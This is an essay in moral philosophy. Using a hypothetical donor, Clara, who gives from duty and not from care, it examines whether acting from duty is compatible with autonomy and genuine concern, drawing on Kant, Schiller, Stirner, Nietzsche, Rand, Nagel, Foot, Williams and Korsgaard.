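Kant argues that the moral law comes from the agent's own reason, so a duty that overrides everything one wants is still not imposed by a master. This is his idea of autonomy, which literally means giving oneself the law. In a footnote on respect, the attitude from which a dutiful person acts, he describes the moral law as one "that we lay upon ourselves" and yet recognise as necessary in itself. Respect has something in common with fear, because we are subject to the law whether or not it suits our self-love, and with inclination, because the law is a consequence of our own will.

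Kant's account of respect is also his answer to Hume. He grants that respect is a feeling, but says that reason produces it, whereas ordinary inclinations and fears come from outside influences. So Clara would not have needed a prior desire for the argument to appeal to, because recognising the duty could itself give her the feeling that moves her. Kant admits that he does not yet see what this respect rests on. Hume would suspect that it is one of the calm passions, and introspection is unlikely to settle the matter, since both men expect the person to feel much the same.

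Autonomy doesn't mean people may choose whatever duties they like. Clara's having got her argument from somebody else doesn't seem to matter either, provided she judged it for herself. The case is harder if she hates the principle but can't stop being moved by it. Kant could tell her that the law is hers because she is rational. She might reply that she is also a person with a life to lead, and that on reflection she does not approve of being moved in this way. If subjugation means being ruled by something one does not endorse, showing that she is ruled by her own reason is not enough to show that she is free.

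Kant did not want people to remain as cold as the man in his example. He observes in the *Groundwork* that nobody can command love as a feeling, so the biblical command to love our neighbour must mean what he calls practical love, which is helping people from duty. According to Beiser, Kant says in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797–98) that we should cultivate our natural sympathy until it becomes part of a virtuous character, and he advises people to visit poorhouses to develop it. Kant also remarks there that someone who often succeeds in doing good to others eventually comes to love them. He would hope for a history like Ben's. Clara, who has never met anyone she helps and has not tried to, may be neglecting a duty even though she pays every month.

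Kant's duty to cultivate sympathy makes feeling subordinate to morality. Beiser points out that Kant wants us to cultivate sympathy for the sake of moral character, while Schiller thought developing our feelings was worthwhile in itself.

### Schiller's joke and his objection

The best-known joke about Kant's ethics is a pair of epigrams by Schiller, from a series of satirical verses called the *Xenien*. In one, a man says, "Gladly I serve my friends, but alas I do it with pleasure", and worries that he is therefore not virtuous. In the other, he is told to try to despise his friends, and then do with aversion what duty commands.

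The joke fails as a criticism of Kant, because despising one's friends would make it easier to see that one was helping them from duty but would not give the help any more moral worth. Beiser argues that Schiller knew this and was making fun of a common misreading. In a letter of June 1794, Schiller told Kant that his aim was to correct this misreading, and in another letter he said that on the chief points of morals he thought "completely like a Kantian".

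His serious objection is in *On Grace and Dignity* (1793). He accepted that reason decides what our duties are, and that a person ruled by impulse is not free, but he disliked the picture of reason holding down everything else in us. He thought Kant had seen how often selfish inclinations pass for virtue, and had therefore distrusted even the kindest ones. In Schiller's comparison, Kant had written for the servants of the house and forgotten its children. Schiller thought the moral law should agree with our sense of freedom, since we give that law to ourselves. Presented so harshly, it looks like "an unfamiliar and positive law" (Winegar's translation, in *An Unfamiliar and Positive Law*), meaning one that some outside authority has simply laid down.

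Schiller's alternative was the beautiful soul, a person in whom duty and inclination agree. He compared such a person to a state in which everything happens as the monarch wishes, yet each citizen feels that he is following his own inclination. The beautiful soul isn't born this way. She has trained her feelings until she can trust them, and she does difficult duties as easily as if by instinct. Schiller believed that this also made virtue more secure. An enemy we have merely knocked down can get up again, he wrote, but one we have made peace with is truly beaten. His comparison resembles Aristotle's contrast between virtue and self-control. Schiller did not show, however, that people at peace with their duties keep to them longer.

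Schiller told a story in a letter about a traveller who finds a wounded man on the road. The traveller at once puts down his load and offers to carry the man to the next village. Asked what will become of the load, he says that he doesn't know and that it hardly concerns him, but that he knows the man needs help and that he is obliged to give it. Schiller's model helper mentions duty, just as Clara would, but he acts more easily than Kant's grieving man.

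Scholars disagree about what Schiller meant by an inclination to duty. Beiser thinks he was describing *how* a person acts, not why. If two people visit a sick friend because they ought to, one resentfully and the other happily, they have the same motive. On Winegar's reading, the beautiful soul's motive is her attraction to duty as such. On both readings, Schiller was not asking for direct care, so Clara seems to satisfy him if she pays gladly because she likes doing her duty, even if she doesn't care about any recipient. His complaint does apply if she pays each month as if it were a fine.

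Schiller did not think duty and emotion could always be in harmony, because emotion is sometimes so strong that a person can do what is right only by struggling against it. Winegar reports Beiser's example of a father whose duty compels him to send his son to certain death in war. Schiller said that such people show dignity instead of grace. He might well have said the same of Kant's man, who has to fight his grief to help anyone.

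### Kant's reply about the slavish mood

Kant answered in a footnote to the second edition of the *Religion*. He praised Schiller's essay and said they agreed on the most important principles. But he would not make grace part of the idea of duty, because duty involves constraint, and there would be no point in commanding people who could never be tempted to disobey. He added that doing one's duty with a cheerful heart is a sign of genuine virtue. Someone who obeys in fear and dejection, he said, has a "slavish frame of mind" and harbours "a hidden hatred of the law".

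Kant agreed that a person can do their duty like a slave, but he blamed the person's attitude, not duty itself. In his lectures he explained that moral constraint need not feel like slavery because it arises from our own free will. It therefore "commands respect, not servile subordination", whereas physical force arouses fear and aversion.

Schiller already accepted that the law is our own and was complaining about how it feels, but Winegar argues that Kant was talking about feeling too. On this reading, merely considering that the moral law comes from our own reason elevates us, as something sublime does, even if we haven't yet obeyed it. So the constraint doesn't feel tyrannical even at the start, and people come to enjoy doing their duty more as they practise it. Beiser puts more weight on the satisfaction of having mastered oneself and acted on one's own principles. Winegar's version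 has an advantage for someone at an early stage, because a person who keeps failing to give what she thinks she should has little self-mastery to enjoy but can still think of the standard as her own.

Kant's remark supplies a weak test for subjugation. Grief makes the friend of humanity dejected while he helps people, so it would be absurd to accuse him of secretly hating the moral law. Cheerfulness can mislead too, since servants may be cheerful because they have never thought of any other life. So Clara's mood is at most a clue to whether she endorses her motive.

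The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel took the objection further, saying in a passage Winegar quotes that Kant's moral agent carries his lord within himself and so "is his own slave". Hegel's objection assumes that a person's inclinations are as much a part of him as his reason, while Kant's defence assumes that his reason represents him. Neither assumption holds for everyone. A man who is trying to stop drinking may side with his reason against his craving, and a man who gives up a harmless love affair because of a principle he can't defend may side with his feelings. Schiller himself told a friend in February 1795 that Kant's reply had not convinced him.

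### The people around the grieving man

The grieving man's relations with other people may suffer even if everything Kant says about his will is right: his grief isn't his fault, he does what he ought to do, and the effort is admirable. Suppose his daughter comes to him because her marriage is ending. He listens, finds her a lawyer and gives her a room, all because a father should. She may be grateful and still miss the father who would have been upset for her. He has done nothing wrong, but for now they have both lost something.

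We blame Hume's father for neglecting his child. The grieving man, by contrast, looks after his daughter, and we can't reasonably blame him for feelings he lost through misfortune. But Hume's example shows that a child needs more from a parent than correct behaviour. We value a parent's care partly as a sign of affection, so care without affection lacks part of what the child wanted.

Kant can accept all this. Moral worth measures the credit due to a person's will, and he never says that it measures everything valuable in a friendship or a family. He can add that without a sense of duty the man would have given his daughter nothing, and that the man's duty to cultivate sympathy requires him to try to recover what he has lost. She might be especially moved that he helped her when it was so hard for him. Still, she would hope that he gets better, and not only because he might then help her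 more reliably. If her hope makes sense, his feeling for her has a value that an account of moral worth leaves out. Schiller believed something close to this about feeling in general.

The objection is weaker when the help goes to strangers. A stranger who receives food from the grieving man wants the food, and perhaps courtesy, but has no earlier affection to miss. Clara never meets the people she helps, so her indifference can't damage a relationship with them. It would matter more if she were looking after her friends.

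## Stirner, Nietzsche and Rand: the charge that duty enslaves the helper

Kant answered the charge that duty enslaves people by saying that they impose the moral law on themselves. Max Stirner, a German schoolteacher loosely connected to Hegel's followers, thought this only put the master inside the person. Friedrich Nietzsche suspected that a sense of duty comes from habit, fear and a taste for hurting oneself, and the Russian-born American novelist Ayn Rand called duty one of the most destructive ideas in moral philosophy. Stirner, Nietzsche and Rand all allowed that a free person may help others, though readers often take them for enemies of kindness.

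### Stirner's fixed idea

In *The Ego and His Own* (1844), Stirner described most people around him as inmates of a madhouse so large that they seemed to walk about free. Each had a fixed idea, which Stirner defined as "an idea that has subjected the man to itself". He thought a comfortable citizen who believes it is his mission to be virtuous has the same illness as a lunatic who believes he is the emperor of Japan, since neither dares to doubt his belief.

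Stirner found this servitude in people who had given up religion too. The philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach wanted love of humanity to replace love of God, and other critics of the church had substituted a law of reason for God's commandments. Stirner called this a change of masters. The laws now come from "Man", with a capital letter, instead of God, but each actual man must still serve something above him.

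Stirner judged whether an idea possesses someone by whether they refuse to question the idea itself. He said that a man who burns with love of justice will gladly investigate what justice demands, but not whether it is anything at all. For Stirner, an aim remains a person's own as long as they keep it in their power and treat it as open to question, even if they pursue it as zealously as any fanatic.

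By this standard, Clara's giving looks rather free. She treats premise 4 as open to question and would cancel her payment if she lost the argument. Her critics call this instability, but Stirner would say it shows that she owns the belief. Anyone who accepts his test will therefore find it hard to accuse her of being both unstable and enslaved by the same belief. Stirner would have to look for her fixed idea in her wish to do right, since she may often have asked what is right without ever asking whether she has to do it.

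Even then, never having asked a question is different from being unable to ask it. Stirner's evidence is that a moral man shudders when asked whether he has ever doubted, for example, that filial piety is a sacred duty. Some people do shudder because they dare not think, but others shudder because they see the answer at once, as most of us would if asked whether it might be all right to starve a child.

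### Love without a commandment

Stirner had no objection to helping people. He said that he loved everyone, and that he could happily give up countless pleasures for another person, or risk his life and freedom. He loved people because it made him happy, and added, "I know no 'commandment of love'". But he objected to owing them love. Parents, nations and fellow human beings all claim a right to be loved, and if they have it, they can collect a person's love as a toll.

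He also thought commanded love was worse for the people who receive it. Feuerbach had complained that religious love is love of a man only for God's sake. Stirner asked whether moral love is any different, or whether it is love of the man for the sake of morality. This is the charge of hollowness, and it applies to Clara if she wants the strangers fed only as a way of doing right.

Stirner thought principle could also make people cruel. In *The Mysteries of Paris*, a popular novel of the time, the virtuous Prince Rudolph plans the torture of wicked people because they deserve it. Stirner said he could kill people but not torture them, because their torment tormented him. The example counts against principles of punishment, which can require someone to ignore a victim's pain. Clara's principle requires her to relieve pain, and if she follows it too far, she is more likely to harm herself than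 the strangers.

Stirner's own kind of love leaves out anyone he doesn't happen to love. When he saw a troubled crease on the forehead of someone he loved, he kissed it away for his own sake, because he couldn't bear to see it. If he didn't love the person, he said, the creases wouldn't trouble him. He recognized that people in need would have to beg and rely on chance to meet someone loving, so he preferred to appeal to other people's selfishness and offer something in return. A refugee with nothing to trade would get little from this. If Anna and Clara both dropped their obligations, as the writer Nate Soares has more recently advised conscientious people to do, Anna would carry on giving and Clara would probably stop.

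### Nietzsche on pity

In *Daybreak* (1881), Nietzsche treated the modern admiration for selflessness as a leftover from Christianity. He argued that as freethinkers gave up the church's dogmas, they justified themselves by trying to outdo Christians in love of humanity. In his view Comte, who coined the word "altruism", went furthest with his motto "live for others". Nietzsche thought this movement pressed each person to become a useful part of some larger whole, and that it would weaken individuals.

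He then turned to pity, asking, ninety years before Singer's pond example, why we jump in after somebody who has fallen into the water, even when we feel no affection for them. Nietzsche answered that we are thinking very much of ourselves, though not consciously, just as someone who slips recovers their balance without deliberating. He was rejecting the usual view that we act out of pity and think only of the other person. On his account, we would feel powerless or cowardly if we stood by, the accident reminds us of our own danger, and a rescue brings praise. He added that when we could easily avoid the sight of suffering, we tend to approach only if we can appear as the powerful helper, are sure of applause, or are bored.

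This is a believable account of mixed motives, but it fails as an argument that nobody cares about the person in the water, partly because Nietzsche himself said that we never do such things from one motive. One of the pleasures he listed is the relief of ending an injustice that makes us indignant. As with Lincoln and the piglets, that relief depends on having cared about something besides oneself.

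Nietzsche's claims about the value of pity are separate from these claims about its origin. He thought pity was harmful because the person who pities also suffers, so pity "increases the amount of suffering in the world". In his view, someone who deliberately looked for occasions to pity every day would become ill and melancholy, and a person who wants to serve humanity as a physician must guard against pity because it will paralyse them at the decisive moment. He also thought there was something humiliating in suffering and something superior in pitying it.

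All of this counts against Anna, if it counts against anyone, because she is the one the news upsets. Nietzsche is almost on Clara's side here, since she feels no pity and so adds nothing to the world's suffering, and her hand is as steady as the physician's.

Nietzsche made a further objection in *The Gay Science* (1882). He argued that people who rush to help usually know little about the sufferer's life, and may take away a misfortune that the person needed to go through. They may also be using other people's troubles to avoid the harder work of following their own path. He advised people to help their friends, whose distress they fully understand. This advice is sensible for a friend's divorce but much less so for a famine, because a stranger can understand the distress well enough to send food.

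Nietzsche knew that the origin of a practice is distinct from its value, though he did not always keep the two separate. Elsewhere in *Daybreak* (*The Dawn of Day* in an older translation), he said that once we can explain how people came to believe in God, we no longer need to prove that God doesn't exist. But in a part of *The Gay Science* that he added in 1887, he wrote that even if a morality grew out of an error, that would not settle its worth. Likewise, if Clara first read Singer to impress somebody at a party, that would have no bearing on whether she ought to give.

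He was also less hostile to moral conduct than his reputation suggests. He said he denied morality as he denied alchemy. Alchemists did act on their beliefs, but the beliefs were false. He said people should still do many of the acts called moral, but from other motives. So he would object to Clara's reason for giving, but he might not object to the payment.

### Conscience and guilt

Nietzsche's remarks on conscience apply more closely to Clara. In *The Gay Science* he asked why people who are sure something is right because their conscience says so listen to their conscience. Their judgement has a history in their likes, dislikes and experiences. They may be repeating what they have heard since childhood, and their firmness may be only stubbornness. Clara can answer part of this, since she met the argument as an adult and checked its premises. She would find it harder to explain why she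 feels so strongly bound by the word "ought".

In the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche connected the German word for guilt, *Schuld*, with *Schulden*, debts, and imagined an early world in which a creditor could take payment in the pleasure of hurting the debtor. He argued that when people came to live in settled societies, they could no longer freely vent their cruelty on others, so they turned it on themselves. He called the result bad conscience, and said that the delight selfless people take in denying themselves is a form of the same cruelty.

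Nietzsche had no records of this prehistory, and even a correct account of how guilt arose would not show what moves a particular donor. Still, he described a type of person most of us have met. Clara could be one if she gives each month as though paying a fine. Suppose a friend shows her a way to do the same good at half the cost. If she wants the strangers fed, or wants to do right, she will take it gladly. If she feels uneasy because giving no longer hurts, Nietzsche may be right about her. Singer's argument would not justify her unease, because it treats the donor's sacrifice as a reason to stop giving at some point, never as a reason to give.

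### Rand's definition of sacrifice

Rand used "altruism" for the doctrine that people have no right to exist for their own sake and that self-sacrifice is their highest duty. In *The Ethics of Emergencies* (1964), she defined sacrifice as giving up something one values for something one values less or not at all. By this definition, a man who spends a fortune to cure a wife he loves sacrifices nothing. Rand said altruism would require him to let her die and spend the money on saving ten women who meant nothing to him, which would be a sacrifice.

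Rand's best-known example comes from a speech in her novel *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), which the Ayn Rand Institute reprints. A mother buys food for her hungry child instead of a hat for herself. Rand says this is not a sacrifice if the mother values the child more than the hat. It is a sacrifice for a mother who values the hat more, would rather let the child starve, and "feeds him only from a sense of duty".

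With these definitions, the case against altruism takes only a few steps:

1. Altruism requires people to sacrifice themselves.
2. To sacrifice is to give up something of greater value for something of lesser value.
3. It is irrational to do that.
4. So altruism requires people to be irrational.

This conclusion doesn't depend on evidence about actual helpers, because step 2 already guarantees that every sacrifice is a net loss. In ordinary English, though, a sacrifice usually means giving up something one values for something that matters more. *Why "Sacrifice" Means Loss, Not Gain* (Biddle, 2013) defends Rand's usage against this objection. In the ordinary sense, the loving mother does sacrifice the hat, and she is rational to do so. Clara believes that a stranger's life matters more than her restaurant meals, so by her own judgement she too gives up the lesser thing. Rand would reply that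 the proper standard is Clara's own happiness. But then the conclusion depends on egoism, and the definition of sacrifice provides no argument for egoism.

Much of the dispute is verbal, as an exchange recounted by Smith (2012) in *Ayn Rand and Altruism, Part 4* shows. The philosopher John Hospers had stayed up for two nights typing a thesis for a student who he thought had been treated unjustly. He told Rand that this was a sacrifice, since he was sleepy for days and his classes suffered. Rand answered that it was generosity, because he valued helping the student more than his sleep, and she admired him for it. They agreed about what he had done and that it was good.

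But she added that she would not have admired it if he had acted from altruistic duty. The student would then have had a right to his help and owed him no gratitude. Smith thinks critics miss this when they object that sacrifice in Rand's sense is impossible because everyone does what they most value at the time. On his reading, an act is self-sacrificial because the person believes their own happiness must give way to some greater good.

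Rand's remaining charge against duty doesn't depend on her definition of sacrifice. In *Causality Versus Duty*, Rand (1970) defined duty as the moral necessity of acting "for no reason other than obedience to some higher authority". She traced this idea to parents who tell a child that he must do something because he must. That is a fair description of some upbringings, and an adult who still lives by such orders may well be subjugated. It doesn't describe Clara, who can give a reason for every payment. Rand accepted only obligations that people choose, such as promises, whereas Clara believes that she had a duty to the strangers before she agreed to anything.

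Rand's complaint that altruism requires too much is harder to dismiss. In a lecture that the Ayn Rand Institute also reprints, she said that the issue was whether other people's need is "the first mortgage on your life", not whether to give a dime to a beggar. She was willing to help strangers in a shipwreck, or to take food and medicine to a sick neighbour who had no money, as an act of good will, but not to spend her life looking for starving people to help. Someone who accepts Singer's stronger principle can never be sure that the next disaster won't cancel their plans, and Rand thought that such a person could not risk valuing anything deeply. A tenth of Clara's income is a much smaller demand. Rand also predicted that people who act from duty push themselves on cheerlessly and soon give up, but she offered no evidence.

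### Possession by a desire

Stirner, Nietzsche and Rand all argue that a person who acts from duty has handed control to something that is not really their own. But people can lose control to a desire as easily as to a principle. Stirner admitted this: his ambitious man has let one passion grow into a despot, and his miser denies himself everything for the sake of treasure. Nietzsche quoted Byron's resolution not to be a slave of any appetite, and Rand despised people who live by whims. If Anna sends money after every news report, against her better judgement, and lies awake when she tries to stop, her compassion controls her at least as much as the argument controls Clara.

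To show that Clara is subjugated and Anna is not, we would need to know what makes a motive someone's own. Stirner's main answer was that a motive is yours if you can drop it. Feuerbach, in a reply available in translation from the LSR project, teased him that by this reasoning anyone who still loves something is subjugated. That is a little unfair, since Stirner allowed himself any love he could give up. But few parents could stop loving their children, and it would be odd to conclude that this love is less their own than a hobby is.

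Stirner also distinguished feelings that other people drill into us from feelings that the world merely arouses. If Anna's parents taught her to feel sorry for the poor, as they taught her to say grace, then her warmth came from outside. Ben's affection for the strangers would be his own because nobody prescribed it, even though it grew after he had read an argument.

Nietzsche said in *Daybreak* that a person's valuation of a thing is their own if it rests on the pleasure or displeasure the thing gives them and nobody else, and that such valuations are very rare. He seems to have had a more demanding standard in mind in *The Gay Science*, where he praised people who survey their strengths and weaknesses and fit them into an artistic plan, removing some of their first nature and adding a good deal of second nature. Clara could do this with her giving, and a habit that began with somebody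 else's essay might become part of a character she has shaped. But Nietzsche gives no way to tell whether the plan was her own or picked up from the people around her.

Rand required people to choose their values and validate them by a rational standard. Clara could say she did this when she read the argument, checked it and found no fault in it. Kant, whom Rand detested, could have said the same about the moral law. Rand can exclude them both only because her standard is the person's own life and happiness, so anyone who uses her test to decide whether duty enslaves Clara has already assumed that it does.

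## Whether an argument can make someone care, 1970 to now

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel held that other people's needs give each of us a reason to help, whatever we want, and that recognising this reason can move us by itself. The first claim contradicts Stirner and Rand, who denied that a stranger's need by itself gives anyone a reason to help. The second contradicts Hume, who thought that no argument could move a person who did not already care about something. Philosophers still disagree about both claims.

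### Buying a coat in August

Nagel begins with prudence. According to *The Status of Altruism* (Ross, 1983), Nagel first gets us to agree that a future benefit to ourselves can give us a reason to act now, and then argues that a benefit to someone else is essentially similar.

Suppose that Clara sees winter coats at half price in August. She is hot and can hardly remember being cold, but she buys one because she will need it in January. A follower of Hume would say she must already want to be comfortable in the future, and that a person without this desire would have no reason to buy the coat. Nagel thinks she doesn't need this extra desire. She will have a reason to wear a coat in January, which is as much a part of her life as August, and she can act on that knowledge.

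She does want the coat, but recognising the reason produced the desire. Nagel calls such a desire motivated. Hunger is unmotivated because it simply comes over us, whereas we come to want to go shopping by thinking about what we will eat tomorrow. Humeans agree that some desires are motivated. Pigden's example is wanting to see a film because one wants to have a good time. The dispute is over whether every motivated desire depends on an unmotivated one, as the desire to see the film depends on the desire for a good time.

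Nagel then extends the argument to other people. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard finds its central idea in the thought that I am one person among others who are equally real. Put simply, the argument is this:

1. When I am in pain, I think there is a reason to stop the pain.
2. I can also describe the situation from outside, as that of a certain person in pain, without mentioning that the person is me.
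3. If I see a reason to stop the pain under the first description, I must see one under the second. Otherwise I am treating myself as real in a way that other people are not.
4. Seen from outside, my pain is no different from anyone else's.
5. So anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to stop it.

Nagel supports the third step with a question parents ask children: "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" If a stranger were standing on my foot, I would resent it as well as dislike it, because I would think he had a reason to get off, which is that he was hurting someone. I would have the same reason to get off if I were standing on his foot.

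This gives Clara an answer to people who complain that help prompted by an argument lacks desire. If Nagel is right, she may want the strangers fed because she has seen that their hunger is a reason to feed them. She need not have wanted it beforehand, or want it as a way of doing right. For Nagel, altruism is pure when somebody else's interest directly influences what a person does (*Nagel's Internalism*). This influence need not come with any warmth. His everyday examples, which appear in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, include telling someone that "he has a flat tire, or a wasp on his hamburger". Few of us feel much for the person we tell, but we tell him for his sake.

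If other people's hunger moves Clara in this way, she has direct care of a cool kind, and she is mistaken when she says that she doesn't care. But she may be right. The thought that moves her may be "I am obliged to give" rather than "they are hungry". A version of Nagel's idea applies to this case too. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes rationalists who hold that believing you are obliged to donate $200 to Oxfam can directly produce a desire to donate it. Clara would then have a real desire that came from an argument, but it would still be a desire to do her duty.

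### Whether Nagel proves too much

Nagel's comparison of altruism with prudence is weakest where it matters most, because at least one good reason for prudence has no counterpart in altruism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it arbitrary to discount the future because later times eventually become the present. Clara will be wearing the coat in January, but she will never become one of the refugees. To defend altruism, Nagel has to rely on the claim that other people are as real as we are. An egoist can accept that and still ask why their pain should concern him.

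Pigden makes a different objection to the argument. Nagel holds that if I act in order to feed someone, it follows that I want them fed, so the desire need not have helped to cause my action. Pigden replies that if John is a son, it follows that he has or had parents, yet his parents still helped to produce him. He grants that it may be *conceivable* for a belief to move someone without a desire behind it, but conceivable things, such as flying pigs, need not exist. If people's beliefs don't in fact move them without desires, a callous person cannot act on other people's needs, and Pigden sees nothing irrational in being callous.

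Another objection is that the argument proves too much. If anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to stop it, then Clara has reasons to act on behalf of every person in pain anywhere, and a tenth of her income would satisfy few of them. Nagel noticed the problem himself, writing in 1986 that when we look at the world impersonally, the trouble with values is "that there are too many of them". He could have replied that other people's reasons weigh very little with us, but the encyclopedia's *Altruism* entry calls this an ad hoc stipulation that hardly differs from egoism. The entry concludes that Nagel's view demands too much altruism from us, while egoism demands none.

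Nagel later accepted that some reasons hold only for the person who has them, such as, perhaps, a runner's reasons for finishing a marathon, but he still thought pain was different. He imagined a man in hospital with severe burns who understands why his own pain is a reason to take a painkiller, but asks why the pain of the man groaning in the next bed is any reason to want that man to have one. Nagel thought this a crazy question, because the other man's pain is just as awful. He admitted that he had little to support this point with, because he found it self-evident. The example is persuasive, but most of the people it persuades already care a little about the man in the next bed.

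Ross tries to make the connection tighter. If a zebra never ran from lions or took any other precaution against them, he argues, we would have no grounds for saying that it saw them as dangerous. So we can't split its fear into a perception of danger and a separate desire to avoid danger that it might have lacked. Ross thinks the same is true of distress. To see someone's distress *as* distress is already to see it as bad, unless something else about the case changes how we see it. He also denies that we first know distress in ourselves and then infer it in others, because to think of myself as a person in distress is to see myself as one among others who could be in distress.

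On this view, if Clara is indifferent to a famine, she may not have fully grasped that people are suffering, and an argument or a photograph that made her grasp it would make her care. Ross allows that people can enjoy an enemy's distress or be amused by it, but says such reactions need a special explanation. Professional torturers are a difficult case for Ross because they have to recognise distress accurately and may have nothing against their victims. He could look for the explanation in a torturer's general view of the world, but if the explanation can be that broad, he could always find one.

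### Foot's volunteers

Philippa Foot praised Nagel's account of prudence, but she did not then believe that morality gives everyone a reason to act. Her 1972 paper *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* takes up Kant's distinction between hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do given what they want, and categorical ones, which are supposed to bind everyone. If I tell a traveller he should take a certain train and then learn he isn't going home after all, I take back the "should". But if I tell a man he should not be cruel and he answers that he doesn't care, I don't take it back. Kant's followers think this difference shows that morality has a special authority.

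Foot replies that etiquette works in the same way. One should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, and this rule applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't apologise on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow. Yet hardly anyone believes that these rules give people who don't care about them a reason to follow them. Foot concludes that a man who sees no reason to obey morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She suspects that our sense that we *have* to be moral comes largely from strict teaching and may be mistaken, just as a person can feel as if they are falling when they aren't moving.

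If Foot is right, morality gives reasons only to people who care about its ends. She doesn't think this would make good people rare or selfish. Kant assumed that anyone who isn't acting from duty is after their own pleasure, but Foot points out that a person may care about the suffering of others and want, "quite simply, their good". She also denies that such a person does the right thing only by luck. Honest dealing may happen to advance a career, but benefiting people is the purpose of charitable acts. This answers Kant only in part, because an act can achieve its kind purpose and still harm someone else, as when King Xuan spared one animal and a sheep was killed in its place.

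By "caring" Foot means having a long-term aim, rather than a passing feeling. In her example, someone who wants to be a respectable philosopher should get up in the morning and work, even if the idea leaves them cold at that moment. Clara may care about the strangers in this sense without noticing it, if feeding people has become one of her long-term aims. Otherwise, Foot would probably be suspicious of her. Foot remarks that a person would have to be "under the spell of the emphatic 'ought'" to sacrifice a great deal for etiquette. Someone who gave away a tenth of her income only because of that word might be under the same spell.

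People who help because they care might stop caring. Foot answers this worry with the example of Leningrad, which German forces besieged from 1941 to 1944. She observes that the citizens don't seem to have been troubled by the thought that only their devotion to the city and to one another, which they might not have had, protected them from the Germans. She suggests that we might even have less to fear if people regarded themselves as volunteers who had joined together to fight for liberty and justice. *Volunteers and Conscripts* (2020) quotes her as finding "an element of deception in the official line about morality", which presents us all as conscripts.

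The remark shows that a loyalty can be both optional and very strong, but it is poor evidence about donors. The people of Leningrad shared a city, an enemy and a famine, and the Soviet authorities punished desertion, so not all of them were volunteers. Someone who donates to relieve distant poverty can stop by cancelling a payment, and nobody near them will know.

Foot later abandoned the view. Pigden reports that an argument by John McDowell was part of the reason. McDowell relied on a point that Foot, who admired Nagel, accepted: if I see that an act will benefit me later, this can move me without a separate desire. He argued that seeing a situation as a virtuous person sees it can also move someone without a separate desire, and that anyone who sees it that way will find a reason to act. Pigden replies that two people may see exactly the same need when only one of them cares about it.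 He thinks that philosophers who define rationality so that the other person must be irrational have won the argument too easily.

### Gin, petrol and a bad husband

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), the British philosopher Bernard Williams took a Humean approach. He called a reason internal if the person could come to be moved by it through sound deliberation, starting from what already moves them. These starting points include desires, but also loyalties, projects, values and usual emotional reactions.

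Williams's best-known example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. He wants to mix it with tonic and drink it, and his belief would explain why he did. But Williams says he has no reason to drink it, because the wish depends on a false belief. By the same rule, people can have reasons they don't know about. If there is gin in the cupboard, the man has a reason to open it. So having an internal reason to do something is quite different from feeling like doing it.

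For Williams, deliberation includes working out means to an end, finding a way to fit several aims together, deciding which of them matters most, and imagining what an outcome would be like. Imagination can produce a new desire or destroy an old one. Clara might read a refugee's diary, picture a week in the camp and find that she now wants the refugees to live. Williams could accept that her new concern came from good deliberation, because it grew from sympathies she already had.

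In *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1989), Williams describes a man who treats his wife badly. We tell him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, and when he asks what it is, we say that she is his wife. He says that he doesn't care. We try everything we can think of and find that nothing in him would lead him to treat her better, however well he deliberated. Williams says that we may call this man selfish, brutal, ungrateful and sexist, and say that it would be better if he changed, but that we can't truly say he has a reason to treat her better.

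Williams calls it bluff to insist that this man has a reason to be nicer. A reason has to be something that a person could act on, and that could therefore help explain what the person did. If no correct reasoning could lead the man to be nicer, a critic who tells him that he has a reason accuses him of a mistake in reasoning he hasn't made, and presents a complaint about his character as a point of logic.

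Williams did think that such talk could sometimes work. The husband might want people he respects to respect him. If they tell him that he has a reason to be kinder, that wish may give him one, and what they said becomes true partly because they said it. The argument then makes him care, or at least behave better, but it does so through his wish for their good opinion, so it won't work on a man who respects nobody.

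The theory protects people from others' demands as well as excusing them. Williams borrowed another example from Henry James, whose character Owen Wingrave comes from a long line of soldiers. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, although he hates everything about military life. By Williams's standard, they may be disappointed in him, but family tradition gives him no reason to join unless something in him responds to it. A philosopher who uses this standard to free Owen from a duty his family imposes may have to excuse the husband too.

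Clara has an internal reason to give, since the argument moved her and, as far as anyone knows, she wasn't relying on a false belief. A classmate who understood the same essay, imagined the famine vividly and felt nothing would have no reason at all to give. Singer would have to find another way to persuade her or stop trying.

### Korsgaard on deliberation and identity

Korsgaard replied to Williams in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). She agreed that a reason must be able to move a person who is thinking rationally, but denied that this favours Hume. Whether it does depends on what sound deliberation includes. If deliberation only helps people pursue and organise the aims they have, the husband may have no reason to be kinder. But if reason also has principles of its own, and one of them requires us to take other people's needs into account, deliberation could lead him to be kinder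 whatever aims he starts with. Since the two sides disagree about whether such principles exist, Williams cannot settle the question by pointing out that the husband remains unmoved.

She also observed that people sometimes fail to be moved by reasons that even Hume's followers accept. Suppose a man wants to live and knows that an injection will save his life, but refuses it because needles terrify him. We conclude that fear has interfered with his reasoning, not that he has no reason to have the injection. Rage, grief or depression might similarly interfere with a person's response to someone else's need. Kant's grieving man could be an example, though he managed to act anyway.

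This leaves the husband's case open. To show that he has a reason, Korsgaard needed a principle that requires concern for others, and in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she looked for it in the way people value themselves. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. They answer by relying on what she calls practical identities, which are descriptions under which they find their lives worth living, such as being somebody's mother, a nurse or a citizen. A nurse who is tired of a difficult patient might consider walking out, then find that she could not do it and still think of herself as a nurse. For Korsgaard, her obligation to stay comes from this identity, which binds her because she endorses it.

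For Clara, this is the most attractive account of duty so far. She might value herself as someone who does not ignore people in need, or who acts on what she believes. If so, she learned from the argument she read what her own standards require, and she is not obeying anyone else when she follows it. If she hates the principle, then on this account it belongs to no identity she endorses, which explains why it feels like subjugation.

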